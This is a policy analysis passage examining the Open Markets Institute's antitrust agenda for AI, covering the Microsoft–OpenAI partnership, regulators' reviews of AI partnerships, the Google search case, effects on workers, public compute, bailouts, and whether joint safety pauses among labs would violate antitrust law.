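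The cap weakens this effect. Once OpenAI is certain to reach it, Microsoft gets the same total whoever wins the customer. The companies haven't disclosed the cap, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, which is 20 percent of $190 billion in revenue. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it may still be far from the cap.

Von Thun and Hanley argue that the partners held back from competing, citing Microsoft's decision to drop its Cortana assistant after it launched Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. This evidence is weak because Cortana had been struggling for years. The contract is better evidence. OpenAI's 2025 announcement lists as a change that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which the earlier terms did not allow. The new agreement still limited how much compute Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology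 before OpenAI declared AGI, although the limit was well above what the leading models of the time needed. An agreement between potential rivals about what one of them may develop is a natural target for antitrust law.

Early access is a smaller concern. OpenAI's products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them. This gives Azure a head start over other clouds, and how much that matters depends on how long they have to wait.

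Microsoft and OpenAI still depend heavily on each other. OpenAI has listed the relationship as a risk to its business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that the company received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it made from Xbox.

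Ending exclusivity has also created new links between cloud providers and AI developers. Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025. A cloud provider with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic has less reason to want a price war between them, and breaking up one exclusive partnership wouldn't solve that problem.

### What the authorities found

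In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about their AI partnerships. Barry Lynn, executive director of the Open Markets Institute, said in *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships* that he was "thrilled". A year later, FTC staff published a report on three of the partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received equity or a share of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude others. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Investors could also see confidential information about the developers' models and finances.

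FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for others to get compute and skilled engineers, raise developers' cost of switching clouds, and give the investors information that their competitors lack. They didn't conclude that any partnership had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but two Republicans objected to the part about possible harms. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became FTC chair a few days later.

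The report supports the institute's account of how the deals work, but it doesn't show that they raised prices or caused a startup to fail.

In Britain, the institute and several other groups asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to examine Microsoft's hold on OpenAI, according to Foxglove's *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024). The CMA took 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction. It found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, so only a later move to actual control would have counted as a new merger, and it decided that there hadn't been one. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's new investors and to a renegotiated contract that let OpenAI get compute elsewhere. The CMA had earlier seen a reasonable chance that any change in control had substantially reduced competition, but without jurisdiction it didn't have to decide whether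 this was so.

Germany's competition authority also thought that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI did too little business in the country at the time for German merger law to apply. The European Commission found that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI, so there was no merger to review (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). It considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, but couldn't review it because Inflection's sales were too small and a recent court ruling had stopped member states from referring such cases.

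Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have examined since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. The exception was the deal between Microsoft and Inflection, where Brazil used a discretionary power to order a review. European authorities have had more success policing companies' conduct. In June 2026, for example, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business tools.

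These outcomes are a good argument for changing the law, as the institute wants, because the authorities mostly never assessed whether the deals were harmful. In September 2025, von Thun and Lavin asked the Commission, in *The EU Must Revise Its Merger Guidelines*, to also consider innovation, security and democracy when it reviews mergers. That wouldn't help with deals that don't count as mergers. A lower threshold for what counts would, though Vaithyanathan warns that it could also catch a lot of ordinary investment. Britain is moving the other way. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA faces legislation to curb its merger review powers.

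### The case for leaving partnerships alone

The law professor Jonathan Barnett sees AI partnerships as an efficient division of labor, in which companies with capital and compute contract with companies that know how to build models. Barnett (2026) calls intervention at this stage "precrime antitrust" because it punishes companies for monopolies they might acquire later.

This is a strong argument. OpenAI couldn't have built its own data centers in 2019, and Microsoft's money helped it become a serious competitor to Google. Without the partnerships, Google might have faced fewer rivals. An investor who builds data centers for one customer also wants some assurance that the customer will stay, which is a legitimate reason for exclusivity. The leading model developers have competed intensely while these deals were in force.

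Von Thun and Hanley accept that startups need a sponsor because training and running large models costs so much, but they argue that sponsors demand too much in return. They say an investor can supply money and chips without requiring an exclusive license or a promise from the startup to stay on its cloud. They are probably right about some terms, and Microsoft's willingness to give up exclusivity in 2026 suggests that the partnership could survive without it. But Microsoft might not have invested without exclusivity in 2019, when OpenAI was much riskier.

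The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the Justice Department that current worries about AI competition "may be unwarranted". It doubts that big platforms can use partnerships to shield themselves from competition. The history of Microsoft and OpenAI gives this view some support. By March 2025, Groza (2025), in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, thought that the companies' looser relationship had all but removed the concerns about OpenAI's independence. No authority had ordered them to change anything.

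Vaithyanathan disagrees that OpenAI became independent, because Microsoft kept a large stake and extensive contractual rights. The investigations may also have encouraged the companies to loosen their terms, but this is hard to tell because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want more suppliers.

Von Thun and Hanley give the institute's broader answer to ICLE, which is that governments acted too late against today's technology giants and should intervene in AI before its leaders entrench themselves. The FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 shows how badly late action can go. The agency lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it ever did. An opponent of early intervention would conclude instead that competition from TikTok limited Meta's power without regulators having to step in.

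The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. If authorities wrongly cancel a partnership, a startup may lose its funding, but it can look for other investors. If they wrongly allow one, the harm may last for decades and be nearly impossible to undo. That risk is a stronger argument for acting early against specific terms, such as exclusivity, than for unwinding whole investments, which could leave a developer without the money to keep training models.

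### The Google search case

The institute would rely on courts to order many of the breakups it proposes, and the Google search case shows that courts can be cautious. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Open Markets Institute says its journalism center urged the Justice Department to dismantle the monopoly and address the risks from AI.

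The department's first proposal, in November 2024, was close to what the institute wanted. Google would have had to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in competing AI companies, and couldn't have bought new ones. Anthropic, in which Google had invested billions, objected that the proposal would hurt it. In March 2025 the department dropped the ban and asked only that Google notify the government before investing in AI companies. It said a ban could have unintended consequences, a worry much like Barnett's and ICLE's.

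In September 2025, Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that competition from AI was already changing the market, which made him reluctant to reshape it. Products like ChatGPT had attracted users and investment on a scale that ordinary search engines hadn't managed for years.

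The institute criticized the ruling as too weak, and it has reason to worry that Google will use its old advantages in the AI market. Von Thun and Hanley had already given the example of Google favoring Gemini on Android phones. Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini for this reason, but Google can still pay to have it preinstalled.

Another reason Daniel Hanley, the institute's senior legal analyst, prefers breakups is that rules about conduct can't keep up with the market. He and von Thun were writing about mergers, but the point applies here too. If people have switched to chatbots by the time competitors receive search data, the data may be worth much less to them. But a breakup can also come too late, because owning Chrome may not matter much either if AI agents start to browse the web for people.

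Google appealed in January 2026. The Justice Department filed its own appeal the following month, more than five years after it had first sued.

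## How does this agenda fit with other plans for governing AI?

Most other plans for AI aim to protect workers, speed up construction or keep AI systems under human control, rather than to address competition. The Open Markets Institute's proposals would help with some of these aims, but they conflict with one safety plan, in which competing AI companies agree to slow down together.

### Protecting workers

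*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) presents a model in which people who fear losing their jobs to AI can be wrong to welcome a monopolist's high prices. In the model, a country buys AI from a foreign monopolist and has two industries that sell only at home. Companies in one industry no longer need unskilled workers once they adopt AI. Those workers all move to the other industry, where each extra worker adds less than the one before, so their wages fall.

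Displaced workers' buying power also depends on how far prices fall. The cost of living in the model is P = a^(1−s) × b^s, where b is the price of goods made with AI, a is the price of everything else and s is the share of spending on goods made with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is one half, a stays the same and the displaced workers' wages drop by 35 percent. If cheap AI halves b, the cost of living falls by 29 percent, and these workers can buy 8 percent less than before. If a monopolist charges so much for AI that b falls by only 20 percent, the cost of living falls by 11 percent, and they can buy 27 percent less. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination of lower wages and smaller price cuts "double harm".

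The high price doesn't bring the old jobs back because companies in the model replace either all their unskilled workers or none, and they keep using AI as long as it is cheaper than their old method. If unskilled wages were half of a company's old costs, the old method would now cost 17.5 percent less than it used to, but AI would still be cheaper, at 20 percent less.

The result depends heavily on this all-or-nothing choice. If companies could replace a few workers at a time, they might rehire some when AI got more expensive, so a high price could help the people AI had displaced. The model also assumes that AI profits leave the country. This fits Portugal better than the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton think it may be a useful approximation wherever few people share in the profits. The model also has only one AI supplier, while the real market has several. It describes a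 possible outcome but doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is.

It does contain a practical warning about regulating AI or compute like a utility. The monopolist charges one fee for access and another for each use, and if a regulator caps only one, the monopolist raises the other. A cap on the hourly price of compute would therefore need matching limits on things like sign-up charges and minimum commitments.

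Competition can remove only part of the harm, because the displaced workers in the illustration lose 8 percent even when AI is cheap. Athey and Scott Morton therefore also want governments to help displaced workers move into jobs where they would be productive, such as nursing and teaching.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with the kind of AI that companies build. They think only technology that creates new tasks for people is unambiguously good for workers, and that developers neglect it, partly because of a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Antitrust enforcement is one of nine policy directions they consider, along with tax reform, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise. Antitrust enforcement would help if startups with fair access to compute wanted to build different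 products from the big companies, but they might just compete to sell the same automation for less.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, prioritizes workers' bargaining power. In a webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) said its alarm about AI was "pretty low" because technology mostly affects how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. It wants better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and low unemployment. This is close to Callaci's view that unions protect workers better than competition between employers does.

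One of its ideas, a "token tax" on AI use, would slow adoption, but it would also raise prices, much as the monopolist's fees do in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Unlike those fees, the tax would go to the government, which could spend it on displaced workers.

The bargaining plan has its own weakness. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so unions would lose much of their power if AI could do most of their members' work. In that case, the Economic Policy Institute says, "ownership has to be redistributed", because whoever owns the AI would get the benefits. Breaking up a company doesn't redistribute ownership, since the same shareholders end up owning both halves. The institute also says direct studies of AI's effect on jobs are fairly neutral so far, so it isn't yet clear that anything this drastic is necessary.

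### Growth and the "abundance" debate

In their 2025 book *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that too many rules and procedures stop America from building housing, clean energy and infrastructure. That August, the Open Markets Institute and the Revolving Door Project (2025) published a reply called *Debunking the Abundance Agenda*. Callaci wrote it with Kenny Stancil, Hannah Story Brown and others. The Revolving Door Project monitors corporate influence on government.

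Callaci and his co-authors argue that deregulation alone won't produce abundance, because private companies decide how much to sell. As Common Dreams reported, they accuse Klein and Thompson of a "glaring error" in overlooking this. The point also applies to compute, since a cloud monopolist can make more money by selling less even when building permits are easy to get. Stancil also attributes slow progress on clean energy more to private utilities that oppose power lines between states than to environmental review. Callaci and his co-authors would rely instead on antitrust enforcement, public investment, strong unions and tenant protections.

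AI is a side issue in this dispute. The Open Markets Institute's summary of the report says that attacks on environmental laws suit the AI and fossil fuel industries. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, goes further and calls the abundance agenda a "very convenient tool" for justifying those companies' growing energy use. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* describes the movement's ties to industry figures. Those ties are a reason to check the movement's claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

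In *Rethinking State Capacity* (2026), Callaci and Vaheesan take up the related complaint that government hampers itself with its own procedures. They defend public comment periods and environmental reviews, which they say give officials useful information and make policies more legitimate. They are much more critical of courts that strike down regulations and of the White House office that reviews them, which they see as giving business a way to block rules in private. The essay doesn't discuss AI itself, but in its one sentence on data centers, they write that without public safeguards, policies promoting data centers may give big technology companies more power to capture agencies and legislatures.

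Their best evidence is a 2014 Government Accountability Office estimate that 95 percent of federal actions covered by the main environmental review law are excluded from detailed review, and only about 1 percent need a full impact statement. But the estimate counts every action equally, however small. Big projects are the most likely to need a full statement, so that 1 percent could include a large share of the construction that abundance advocates care about.

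Advocates of abundance also say they want a capable government. Gode, in *So You're State Capacity Curious…*, describes an "unglamorous fight" to achieve one, and an advocate quoted in The Nation (2025) presents the movement as constructive criticism of how Democrats run their cities. Neither was answering Callaci, but both could reasonably reply that slow permits for data centers may protect the companies the institute wants to weaken, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have data centers and a new competitor has to build them.

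The essay's main example also suggests that the institute's cloud plans could face long delays and court challenges. In March 2019, a coalition led by the institute asked the FTC to ban noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival employer. The FTC issued the ban in April 2024, and a judge blocked it four months later. Callaci and Vaheesan blame hostile courts and probably a shortage of staff. A new cloud regulator would face the same courts, and if its rules also took five years to issue, most of the working life of an AI chip would pass in the meantime.

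### Public ownership of compute

Public ownership would go further than utility regulation. A government agency or a cooperative would own data centers and rent them out at cost, so no regulator would have to decide how much profit a private owner deserves. Callaci and Vaheesan don't propose this for AI, but they admire two institutions that could serve as models. One is the veterans' health system, which they consider a good example of direct public provision. The other is the Rural Electrification Administration, which gave cheap loans and technical help to customer-owned electric cooperatives. The share of American farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in 1935 to more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s.

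Compute is a harder case than rural electricity. A cooperative would have to replace its chips every few years, while power lines last for decades. AI startups can also already choose between several suppliers, while most farmers in 1935 had none. A public cloud would probably be most useful to universities and small companies, because training a leading model takes more chips than a legislature is likely to pay for.

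It would also let officials decide who gets compute, which is a risk under a government that wants to punish its critics. Callaci and Vaheesan themselves warn that state capacity is "not inherently good".

### No bailout if the boom ends

Governments might also acquire a large stake in AI by rescuing companies that overspent. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), by Matthew Scherer, argues in advance against such rescues. Vaheesan and von Thun are among the credited contributors, but Callaci isn't. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer had suggested a government "backstop" for AI investment, then retreated after a public outcry.

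Scherer's best argument is that technology companies aren't like banks. When a big bank goes bankrupt, customers can't withdraw their money and panic may spread, whereas a bankrupt AI developer can keep operating while a court sorts out its debts. The industry also employs relatively few people. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had when the government rescued it in 2008.

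He adds a new reason to separate the cloud from AI. If a cloud company bets heavily on AI and loses, its ordinary customers' service could be at risk. He also warns that in a crash, smaller cloud companies would fail first and the three giants would try to buy them. The institute would want regulators to block those purchases. But there may be no other buyers with enough money, and American merger policy makes some allowance for a failing company that can't find another buyer.

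The report is much less convincing about AI itself. Scherer writes that generative AI tends to break down on even moderately complex tasks and that there is no evidence it raises productivity. His claim about complex tasks is out of date. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. The case against a bailout doesn't depend on AI being useless, though, since many railroad investors lost everything even though railroads transformed the economy.

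### When rival labs want to slow down

The sharpest conflict is over safety. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

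Each lab has a reason to keep developing AI if its rivals do, so Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement between labs to do this may be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits (the "rule of reason"). But they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could count as one because the labs would be agreeing to stop making new products.

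Felstead uses a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. Under the plan, labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, other labs would stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the danger was under control. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but labs also have little reason to trust each other. A contract between the labs carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

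Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a lab that wrongly counted on leniency could owe three times the damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit from September that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that harmed their paying subscribers.

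### The exemption fight

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption.

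Congress has considered something much narrower. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let labs share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. Sharing a warning about hackers doesn't reduce anyone's output, so allowing it is far easier to defend than allowing a pause. An exemption would also solve a real problem, since Just Security reports that company lawyers discourage even cooperation on security.

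Instead of pausing, labs could agree on limits on their models' capabilities and raise each limit only once they had adequate safeguards. This would carry much the same legal risk as a pause, because competitors would be deciding together how good their products could be.

Hanley and Rao (2026), who work for the Open Markets Institute, were as suspicious of the industry's motives as the Trump administration was. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but it also suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. They have unlikely allies in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors free markets. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of the antitrust experts it asked wanted Congress to write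 a special exemption. Most thought guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would be useful, and one preferred direct regulation of AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies for safe harbors covering cooperation on safety and cybersecurity.

### Are a few big labs safer?

A safety advocate could object to the whole antimonopoly program. If it gives startups cheap compute on equal terms, more companies will be able to build dangerous models. Suppose every lab has a 10 percent chance of breaking a pause, independently of the others. The chance that every lab complies would be 66 percent with four labs, but only 28 percent with twelve. A regulator can also watch four companies more closely than twelve.

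However, the leading labs have raced even though there are few of them. In 2023, only a handful of companies could train the most advanced models, and none of them paused when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause.

Antimonopolists also fear that a few big labs would end up controlling whoever supervises them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an AI oligopoly would damage national security and politics as well as the economy. Athey and Scott Morton think concentrated ownership may give AI companies more political power and make them harder to tax. Some historical evidence supports this fear. Callaci and Vaheesan describe how New Deal farm programs strengthened the American Farm Bureau Federation, which then used its power to weaken later reforms. A regulator may also hesitate to shut down an unsafe model if half the economy runs on it and there is no other supplier.

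Open models are the hardest case. Antimonopolists tend to like them because they put pressure on the leading labs' prices. But Amodei argues that once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't withdraw access or fix the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replies that safety rules for open models could entrench the biggest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both can be right, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also benefit the companies that lobbied for it.

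Much of this conflict would disappear if Congress set the limits itself. A lab that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, so it needs no antitrust exemption, and the law could cover any number of labs. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely one in the near term. The law still wouldn't cover labs in China. Similarly, an American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect labs from competition authorities in Europe.
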